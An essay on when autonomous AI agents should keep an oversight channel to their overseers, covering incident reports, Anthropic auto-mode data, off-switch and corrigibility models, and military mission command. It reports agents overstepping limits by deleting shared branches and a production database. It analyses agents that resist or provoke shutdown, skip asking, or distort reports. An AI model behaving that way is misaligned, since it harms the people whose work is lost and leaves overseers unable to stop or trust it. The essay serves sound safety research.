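# When Should Autonomous AI Agents Keep a Channel Back to Their Overseers?

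## What an oversight channel does and what it costs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, over many steps without a person directing each one. Its overseer is the person or organisation with the authority and duty to supervise it. An oversight channel is any link by which the agent reports to its overseer and the overseer can send back corrections, permissions or a stop order. An older term, command and control (C2), refers in military use to the exercise of authority over forces and in computer security to the link by which an operator directs software on other machines. Some agents work with a channel open the whole time, while others get their instructions and run alone until they finish.

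Agents that work through the night are now common. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories for the AI company Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving firm Nuro who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning.

Suppose an engineer does the same on a company's servers and leaves the agent two jobs. It is to "clean up old branches" and then move the customer records into a new layout, which programmers call a migration. A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, and it can be stored on the engineer's own machine or on a server the whole team shares. The engineer means only the branches on the machine, but the agent includes those on the shared server. It deletes every branch whose name matches a pattern, including a colleague's unfinished work. Anthropic's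 *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of safeguards for the company's coding agent, draws on an internal log of real incidents. In one, an agent deleted shared branches after receiving almost the same request. The log also includes an agent's attempts to run migrations on a production database, the live one that a business runs on.

Without a channel, the engineer doesn't learn of the deletions until morning, after the agent has spent hours on the customer records. With one, the agent may send the list of branches to the engineer's phone before deleting anything, and the engineer can settle which to delete by replying "only mine". If the agent sees nothing doubtful in the instruction, it may not ask, but the engineer may happen to check the phone, see the deletions and stop the run. The engineer may also be asleep and miss an accurate report.

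### Reports up, orders down

An oversight channel carries an agent's reports and questions to its overseers and brings back their answers, corrections and stop orders. Remote Control, a Claude Code feature that Anthropic documents in detail, works in both directions. It shows the agent's conversation and tool activity live on the user's phone and can notify them when a long task ends or needs a decision. The user can send new messages from the phone or stop a background task.

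An overseer can use such a link to observe an agent, answer its questions, correct it and stop it. Observing only requires information to flow from the agent to the overseer. A stop order could in principle be sent over a link that runs only the other way, but an overseer who sees nothing has little reason to send one.

Correcting an agent requires more of it than stopping it does, because the agent must work out how the new instruction affects what it has already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that navigate websites by having users add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it mid-task. The extra messages generally helped, but unevenly, and agents built on six strong models often kept relying on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile their earlier actions with the new goal. An engineer who sends "only mine" halfway through the deletions is relying on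 the agent to work out that its earlier deletions have become mistakes.

All four uses fail if nobody is watching. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell and lay trapped at the foot of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button within reach. He died ten days later. Similarly, an agent's transcript that nobody reads during the run can only help with repairs afterwards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, point to a commitment by Chinese developers to flag critical operations to users as they occur, because users cannot reasonably monitor every step. Software can also do some of the monitoring. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*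 describes automated monitors that halt a run or call in a person when they detect an anomaly.

### Stopping is not repairing

An agent is interruptible if overseers can pause, redirect or stop it at any point and it does not prevent them from doing so. There is good reason to treat reversing an agent's actions separately, although Bengio and colleagues include it in their definition of interruptibility. Error recovery means finding a fault after an agent has started work, correcting the agent and repairing what it did. The blast radius of a failure is the range of systems, people and property it can harm.

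If the engineer wakes at ten past one and sends a stop order that halts the agent within a second, the agent is perfectly interruptible, but the colleague's branch is still gone. The engineer can recover it only if somebody kept a copy. If an agent is instead working on a disposable duplicate of the codebase and nobody can reach it, it can't be interrupted, but recovery is trivial because the engineer can throw the duplicate away.

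How much damage an agent can do depends mostly on decisions made before the run. If the agent's credentials had covered only the engineer's own branches, the misreading would have produced an error message. Limits like this work even when the phone is switched off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for permissions this narrow, down to read-only access to particular rows of a database, and says that an agent handing part of its task to another should pass on only a strict subset of its permissions.

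Sometimes only safeguards set up in advance could have prevented the harm. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that in April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the live database and its backups in a single call. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task and records a 30-hour outage. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a notification, understand it and send a stop order. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting might have worked, and so might keeping backups that the same call couldn't reach. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that emergency switches and rollbacks may be ineffective against agents that act at superhuman speed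 or take irreversible actions.

Rollback, which restores an agent to a state saved earlier, is only a partial repair because it does not also restore payment systems, mailboxes and outside databases. The formal model in *Safe to Resume?* (2026) treats these systems separately for this reason. A restored agent may have no record of an email that a customer has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore pairs rollback with compensating actions for effects that have already occurred, where such actions exist. A refund can offset a payment, for example, but no action can undo a customer's reading of an email.

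Even the saved state may be a bad place to restart. In tests on file tasks, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, found that a restart could appear successful, with the state restored accurately and the task completed, even though the rules disallowed that starting point. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. A claim that an agent's mistakes are recoverable deserves little weight until someone has tested recovery in practice.

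A stop order can also fail to stop everything. Agents often start helper agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which an operator terminates the supervising agent while its helpers keep running unnoticed. If the helpers were doing the deleting, the engineer's stop order would end the conversation on the phone, but the deletions would continue.

### What the channel costs

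The most obvious drawback of an oversight channel is delay. An agent that sends a question at 11 p.m. and waits until 7 a.m. for an answer loses eight hours. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. Auto mode replaces most requests for approval with an automated check.

An oversight channel uses human attention, which is scarcer than time. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and met one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session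 to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a real database might well do better. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, and it suggests that each extra question makes the later answers worse.

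Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones, though some may have wanted a different plan. Formal models try to calculate how often an agent should check in, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. Automated monitoring relieves people of some of the work of oversight, but Partnership on AI warns that it can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agent.

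A channel also makes an agent depend on a link that may fail at either end. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. In a statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests had led to a backlog and slow responses. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stalled cars had blocked traffic and that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's explanation is more instructive for overseers of AI agents, because it shows that a channel can fail even when every message gets through, if too many agents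 need the same few people at once.

A channel also exposes the agent to anyone who takes control of the channel. Claude Code can relay permission requests to a chat application, and Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply there can approve or deny the agent's actions. For Remote Control, the company offers a setting that admits only enrolled devices with a sign-in no more than 18 hours old. Cutting the channel removes this danger, but outsiders can still put hostile instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

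The last drawback of a channel is the power it gives its rightful holder and anyone who can give that holder orders. On 12 June 2026, Perez writes, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The order concerned access to models rather than a link to one running agent, but the company's ability to shut off a service for all its users meant that a government's instruction could lead to a shutdown. A mistaken stop can also do harm. Perez notes that halting an escalator without cause can injure the people on it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Kolt on agents in high-stakes settings whose termination would cause significant economic loss. Laws also differ on what "stop" means and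 who may order one.

### When the link goes silent

Any link can fail, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent will do if it loses contact. This instruction is called the loss-of-link rule, and it takes one of four forms: stop, wait, return or continue.

Claude Code responds in more than one way when the channel or the user is unavailable. When Remote Control runs as a server and cannot reach the network, it follows a stop rule and exits after roughly ten minutes. If a permission request comes up while the user is away from the terminal, the session waits for a response. If an organisation switches Remote Control off while an interactive session is connected, the session continues without it. A drone returns by flying home, while software returns by going back to an earlier state. The *Five-Plane* architecture, for example, allows an unanswered request to time out and trigger a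 rollback.

These can all look the same to the overseer. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "Can't reach" message on the user's screen does not show whether the agent is still working. An engineer needs to know which rule applies before seeing that message.

Stopping when the link drops is the cautious choice for many tasks. If the agent is only reading logs or running experiments on a duplicate, stopping wastes a few hours of computing. But suppose the agent has moved 600,000 of the million customer records into the new layout when the link drops, and the company's website can read only one layout at a time. Stopping there locks out a large share of the customers until somebody wakes up. Waiting also locks them out, but it leaves the agent ready to resume. Returning to the old layout works if the agent prepared a way back before it began and somebody has tested it. Continuing finishes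 the job and is fine as long as the agent hasn't misread this instruction as well.

So no single rule suits even one night's work. Small database changes often run as a unit that either completes or cancels itself, in which case a sudden stop is harmless. For a large migration in batches, a sensible rule might be to stop if the first batch hasn't begun, and otherwise to continue to the next point where the website works. The overseer has to identify those points before going to bed.

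Expiry is a built-in limit of time, place or resources beyond which a system stops without being told. The agent's access might end at 6 a.m., or once it has spent a fixed sum on computing. A stricter version is permission that lapses unless renewed. The server might grant write access for thirty minutes and extend it only if a new approval arrives. Unlike a stop order, which must get through to work, this kind of permission ends when no message gets through.

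That makes permission that lapses unless renewed attractive where the link is poor or the agent might disregard an order, provided the agent can't control the limit. Bengio and colleagues ask that shutdown mechanisms in general be kept outside the agent's control. Lapsing permission can also stop helper agents that outlive their parent, if their access depends on the parent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a design in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. But anybody who can block the renewals can halt the agent, and access may run out between two batches of customer records. If a script sends the renewals automatically, then once again nobody is watching the channel.

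The evidence on when a channel is worth keeping is scattered. Formal models estimate the value of checking in under stated assumptions, and experiments test whether AI agents obey a stop order and how many of them one person can supervise. Incident records show what happens in use, and laws set out who must answer for it. There is also evidence from outside AI. Armed forces have long dealt with subordinates and uncrewed weapons that are out of contact, and the makers of several worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without a user's help, could not recall them after releasing them.

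The comparisons of AI agents to worms and soldiers need testing. A worm runs fixed code and cannot reconsider an instruction that has stopped making sense, but an AI agent sometimes can. A soldier who loses radio contact can use years of shared training to guess what the commander would want, whereas the coding agent that deleted a colleague's branch had only four words to guide it. The soldier may also face a court for guessing badly.

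## Formal models of when a channel is worth keeping

An agent that asks before acting trades time for a person's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest formal model of that trade. A robot is considering an action that has value U to a human, but it does not know U. It can act at once (yielding U), switch itself off (yielding 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot in advance. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, so both receive the same payoff.

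Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2. For example, deleting a batch of old branches might save three hours of confusion or destroy two hours of a colleague's work. If the robot acts without asking, it gains 0.5 on average. If it waits for a human who never errs, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, and the average rises to 1.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Even a robot that is 99% sure of the +3 gains by waiting, though only 0.02. The advantage depends on the robot's doubt, because a robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. If it also suspects that the human may err, it does better, by its own estimate, to go ahead. Designers can't fix this by making the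 robot doubt everything, because a robot that knows too little about what the human wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. For less extreme cases, they model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The gain from waiting is then the variance of the robot's belief about U, times a measure of how closely the human's approvals track U, minus a penalty. The penalty is the size of the robot's average estimate of U times the chance that the human overrules the robot.

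Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of belief and error, which makes the branch example easy to extend. If the overseer errs with probability e, waiting yields

0.5 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 2 × e = 1.5 − 2.5e.

That beats acting alone only while e is below 0.4. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin brings the average down to 0.25, half of what the agent would achieve unsupervised. If each question reduces the payoff by k, the threshold falls to (1 − k)/2.5. At k = 0.5 the overseer can be wrong at most 20% of the time, and at k = 1 even a perfect overseer isn't worth asking.

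A single error rate combines two mistakes that have different effects in practice. Approving a bad action leaves the outcome the same as if the agent hadn't asked, while blocking a good action loses the value it would have produced. In Anthropic's test, paid coders caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An overseer who does only that well, but never blocks a good action, still raises the average from 0.5 to 0.636. In this model, a careless overseer who approves nearly everything therefore does little harm or good.

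Most of an agent's actions also have much less than a 50% chance of being bad. If one in a hundred is bad and wastes two hours, asking this overseer saves an average of 0.0027 hours per question, or about ten seconds, which is probably less time than it takes to read the question.

Overseers may also be poor judges of their own error rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They tested the code and looked over its results, but their checks could not have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. So an organisation can't estimate e by asking its reviewers how sure they are.

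### What each side knows

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But an agent that has spent three hours reading a codebase knows relevant things that its overseer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent in this position may do best by sometimes acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

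Their example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code written for one version, and only the assistant knows which. Code for 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails gracefully. Code for 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

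If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code can do little damage and the human can infer from being asked that the code is new.

This depends on the assistant being unable to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. If it can't, improving the channel can make it defer less. In one constructed case, adding a single possible message takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking. The expected payoff doesn't fall, so this is harmless if the agent and the human share the same goals, but it is more worrying if their goals only roughly match. The overnight agent should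 therefore give the engineer enough information to decide, by listing each branch's owner and last change rather than just asking "Delete 14 branches?"

A question can also fail because the overseer doesn't treat it as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab scores +430 and a hazardous one −840, so the average is +49 and the operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The robot's sensors have detected that the shelf bracket is giving way, but asking would subtract 100 from the score and change nothing. The robot therefore grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls. If both sides understand a question to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator stops the grab, and the team gains 96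 on average compared with never asking. An agent that sends dozens of harmless requests a night, as coding agents often do, teaches its overseer not to read a question as a warning.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to many steps and include penalties for asking and for overseeing. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by asking less often cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The main condition is that when either side changes its own behaviour, its payoff and a single shared quantity change by the same amount. Another is that asking is a burden to the agent. Overman and Bayati present these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, since they are not guaranteed to hold otherwise.

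In their simulations, a human who knew nothing about the task picked at random, when asked, among moves that avoided immediate danger. The pair still learned to finish the task without a safety violation, which is an encouraging result about weak overseers. But the human in this game cannot override an agent that chooses not to ask, so all of the safety comes from the agent's willingness to ask.

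### How often to check in

A night's work contains hundreds of actions, and a fault in one of them may keep doing damage until somebody looks. Suppose an overseer checks every T hours, each check costs c, faults arise at a rate of r per hour, and a fault does h of harm per hour until the next check finds it. Checking costs c/T per hour. A fault starts on average midway between checks and so runs for T/2 hours, which adds rhT/2. The total hourly cost is

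c/T + rhT/2.

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(rh)).

With c = $5, one fault per hundred hours and h = $1,000, T is one hour, and checks and undetected faults each cost $5 an hour. Because of the square root, T is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated fault rate. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the best interval only halves. Checking twice as often as is optimal raises the total cost by just a quarter.

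That forgiveness disappears when the rate of harm grows. Suppose a fault starts at the same $1,000 an hour, but the rate doubles every ten minutes, as it might if other programs copy corrupted records and pass them on. After an hour, the fault is doing damage at $64,000 an hour. If it began just after a check, it has cost about $15,100 by the next check an hour later, compared with $1,000 under steady harm. The expected hourly costs are as follows.

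| Time between checks | Steady harm | Harm doubling every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $21.25 | $21.82 |
| 30 minutes | $12.50 | $15.69 |
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $39.02 |
| 2 hours | $12.50 | $1,184 |

When harm doubles every ten minutes, the best interval drops to about 29 minutes. Checking too often still wastes only a few dollars, but checking too rarely is now ruinous, so an overseer who doesn't know whether harm will grow should err towards frequent checks. The formula would give 48 doublings over an eight-hour night, but the fault would run out of things to damage long before then. After that, the loss depends on the blast radius and the interval hardly matters. No schedule of checks would have caught the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

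The formula makes several doubtful assumptions. One is that each check catches every fault. If each check misses half of the faults, the best interval in the steady case shortens to about 35 minutes and the hourly cost rises to about $17. But *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent checks can wear reviewers down. Past some point, an extra check may therefore catch fewer faults than it causes reviewers to miss in the other checks.

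The formula also assumes a constant fault rate. *Cadence* (2026) tested automated monitors that inspected a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Among runs that were already going badly, the share of problems solved fell from 23.87% with checks every 3 steps to 14.19% with checks every 15. Healthy runs stayed above 88% at every interval, so the extra checks mostly wasted computing. A sensible overseer would check rarely at first, then more often at the first sign of trouble. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) formally models that decision, with a supervisor who has seen an error choosing whether to take over, how closely to check and when to hand control back.

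Harm per hour is a simplification too. *When Should Users Check?* (MacLellan, 2025) models how often agents should ask for confirmation in multi-step tasks, and describes users going through a cycle of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. Diagnosing and redoing take longer the more work the agent has built on a mistake. Even a fault that damages nothing outside the task therefore takes longer to fix the later the user catches it.

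### A channel that can fail or be seized

So far the channel has always worked and has belonged to the right person. Let A be the loss it would avert if it worked perfectly, and q the chance that a message gets through when needed and the agent obeys it. Let C be the cost of upkeep, including the overseer's time, and M the expected cost of mistaken stops. Finally, let s be the chance that an outsider seizes the channel and L the loss if that happens. The channel is worth keeping if

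qA > C + M + sL.

Take an eight-hour night with steady harm and the same figures as before. Faults cost $320 on average if nobody looks until morning and $40 with hourly checks, so A is $280. A channel that works nine nights in ten averts $252 on average. The seven extra checks cost $35, and a 2% chance of a mistaken stop costing $500 adds $10. The channel is therefore worth keeping if the expected loss from seizure is below $207 a night. If an intruder could do $10,000 of damage, the chance of seizure must be below about 2% a night, and if the intruder could do $1 million of damage, it must be below about one in 4,800.

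The calculation should also include the loss-of-link rule. If the agent stops whenever the link drops, it will stop one night in ten, probably unnecessarily. At $500 each, those stops cost up to $50 a night on average, five times as much as the mistaken orders.

An intruder who seizes a link that carries only stop orders can halt the work, but one who seizes a link that carries new instructions can use every permission the agent has. This is a good reason to separate the two links and guard the second more heavily. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) makes a related point in defining interruption, where the aim is for the agent to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message. Stricter identity checks reduce s, but they also reduce q because they make it more likely that the rightful overseer can't get in.

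The inequality treats seizure as an accident with a fixed probability, which is too favorable to keeping the channel. Attackers choose their targets, and outsiders have seized real control channels, so s probably rises with L. A single channel that commands a thousand agents can avert a thousand times the loss, but it is also a far more attractive target and can fail for all of them at once.

### When to hand over the decision

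Economists have long studied the related question of whether a principal, such as an owner or manager, should let a better-informed subordinate decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager with too much to read ends up approving what subordinates propose, which gives the subordinates real authority. Similarly, an engineer who approves 97% of a coding agent's requests keeps formal authority but may have lost most real authority. Aghion and Tirole find that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. They list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority, and people supervising coding agents often face both.

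Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegating a decision with keeping it and asking for advice. Suppose the right setting for a dial is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The subordinate knows the right setting but would like the dial 10 points higher than the principal would. Let the loss be the square of the error. If the principal delegates, the error is always 10 and the loss is 100. If the principal asks for advice instead, the subordinate has a reason to exaggerate, so the principal can reliably learn at most whether the right setting is above or below 30. The average loss is then about 308, compared with about 833 if the principal decides without advice.

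Delegation is better here because the subordinate's aims are close to the principal's and it knows much more than the principal does. If the gap in aims grows to 30 points, the loss from delegating rises to 900, and the principal does better by ignoring the subordinate and setting the dial at 50.

The off-switch game doesn't account for an agent that has its own reasons to distort its reports, which makes the channel less informative. The reports are least reliable when the agent's aims are furthest from the overseer's, which is when the overseer most needs them. Evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, such as server logs, avoids this problem.

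The economic models assume that the principal knows roughly how far the agent's aims differ from its own, but an overseer of an AI agent often doesn't know this. The gap may also come from a misreading rather than a difference in aims, as with the engineer's four-word instruction, and then a single honest question closes it. In that case each side knows something the other doesn't, and handing over the decision permanently would lose what the engineer knows.

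### Agents that resist the channel or seek its use

All of these calculations fail if the agent interferes with the channel, which it could learn to do in training. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns from the interruptions to stay inside, although nobody meant them to be part of the task.

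Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it converges on the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. One term in a learning method's update rule can determine whether it has this property. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. An interruption doesn't change which action is best, so Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be one a person forced on it. Interruptions therefore affect the values Sarsa learns, though a simple change to the method fixes this.

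The proofs for these two methods assume a correct reward function and a finite environment that the agent explores forever. They concern what an agent learns from being stopped, so they offer little assurance about an agent that can predict a stop. The methods also conflict with the off-switch game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat a stop as evidence that it has misjudged what the human wants. A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from a stop, but an engineer who halts a deletion would presumably want the agent to learn from it.

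Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, pose the harder version, the shutdown problem. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds helper agents only if they also obey, and otherwise does its job. The obvious design rewards the agent for the task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does.

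Suppose an agent values completing its task at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 7 if it does nothing. If it can give up 1 unit of task value to cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it resists shutdown. If shutdown is instead worth 16, the agent expects 13 if it does nothing and 15.3 if it gives up the same unit to make a press 90% likely, so it seeks shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do deliberate harm to provoke its programmers into pressing the button. When interfering uses up 1 unit of task value, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 to it. The range narrows as interference uses up less task value, and if it uses up none, shutdown must be worth exactly 10. An agent that is indifferent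 in this way also has little or no reason to repair a broken button or restore a dropped link.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more general versions. Agents that prefer the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have some preference about whether it is pressed. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This is a problem for long tasks, which need patient agents.

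Uncertainty about human wishes, the remedy in the off-switch game, may not be enough to make an agent let people stop it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The agent would study which drugs work best and still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, not about whether that is the right goal, so its programmers' alarm gives it no reason to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

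Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the preference altogether. The agent would have preferences between courses of action that end at the same time, but not between those that end at different times. It would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however good either became. Thornley argues that such an agent pursues its goals as if certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, and so won't give anything up to delay it. Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, in case agents turn out neither to share human goals nor to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in a game where an agent unsure of human preferences can also block or cause its own shutdown.

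In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions both Thornley's account of the problem and the proposed solution. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before it is asked to stop. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and because an agent that cares about human wishes will care that it was asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He objects to the solution because an agent with no preference for running longer gives up whatever it would have gained in the extra time. In a simple grid world where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, such an agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins are available.

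Thorstad is mainly addressing arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but the objection to the theorems seems right for ordinary agents. A coding agent that has learned to follow instructions has some reason to follow a stop order, though current models' compliance varies with how clearly someone words it. However, the objection assumes that the agent cares what people want, and Thornley's proposal is for cases where it doesn't. The loss in performance also looks smaller for an overnight job, which usually has a natural end, than for an agent expected to keep a service running for months.

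Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, which makes sense for overseers too. An agent uses the channel well when it notices it has deleted the wrong branches and asks the engineer to stop it. The danger is that an agent might manufacture a reason to be stopped.

### Numbers nobody has

Choosing numbers for these models is mostly guesswork. Nobody appears to have published an hourly fault rate for agents doing ordinary work, or how much harm an undetected fault does per hour and how quickly that harm grows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring related quantities, including the rate of failures per opportunity, the delay before detection and the effects that remain after recovery.

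Overseers' error rates are only partly known. Anthropic's testers provide a rate for missed dangers under test conditions, but the models also depend on how often real overseers block good actions. A rejected request doesn't show whether the rejection was right. An agent's average accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps the second system gave better signals about which answers to doubt.

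Mistaken stops and seizures of the channel are even harder to estimate. An organisation could estimate the loss from a mistaken stop by deliberately halting some healthy runs and timing the recovery, which would do little harm on a disposable copy of the codebase. This kind of trial can't show how often an attacker will try to take the channel. A year without an attempt is weak evidence that future attempts will be rare, especially if the agents have since gained access to something more valuable.

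## Military doctrine for subordinates who are out of contact

Armed forces have long had to decide how much to leave to subordinates they might not be able to reach. Their best-known answer is mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and letting them choose the method. It dates from a time when an order could take hours to reach a commander in the field, and the battle had changed by the time it arrived.

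### Orders that arrived too late

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was certain to hold beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. According to the U.S. Army's current manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), Moltke wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. He thought a commander who kept stepping in spoiled other people's work and took on more than one person could do. An engineer who has to answer a hundred permission requests from a coding agent in one night is overloaded in the same way.

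*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* (Stahel, 2025) traces mission command to a royal order of December 1858, which told Prussian generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander who took up the reform, recorded that a general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general said the king had made the man a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, junior officers tended not to wait long for orders, and their initiative sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes.

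Many Prussian officers distrusted the idea. Stahel describes a group called the "normal-tacticians", who thought infantry attacks had become too complicated to stay coordinated if every officer improvised. They wanted binding drills instead. The army chose independence in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued into the next century.

Navies had already developed similar habits because of distance. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives the example of Captain Arthur Phillip, whom the British government sent to found a colony at Botany Bay in 1788. Phillip decided Sydney Cove was a better site and put the colony there. He had little or no contact with his superiors for several years. In the First World War, Lieutenant Henry Stoker took a submarine through the Dardanelles with orders to sink any minelayers he saw and then "run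 amok" in the Sea of Marmara. He had to decide for himself how best to do that.

The US Army's 1905 regulations also told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way. In a 1915 article quoted by the Navy Warfare Development Command (2001), Lieutenant Commander Knox wrote that doctrine should let subordinates act promptly, in line with the commander-in-chief's intentions, without referring each decision upwards. An engineer who writes instructions at 10 p.m. for a migration that starts at 3 a.m. is in much the same position as the Army officers, because the situation might change before the migration starts.

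### What a subordinate receives beforehand

Mission command takes a lot of preparation. The subordinate first needs the "commander's intent", a statement of why the operation is happening and what the situation should look like when it ends. The Army wants this statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

A superior can check beforehand whether a subordinate has understood the purpose of an order. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman promised in his reply to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, which showed that he understood the purpose as well as the task. The same check works on a coding agent.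 If an engineer had asked the agent for a plan, they might have seen that it included branches on the shared server.

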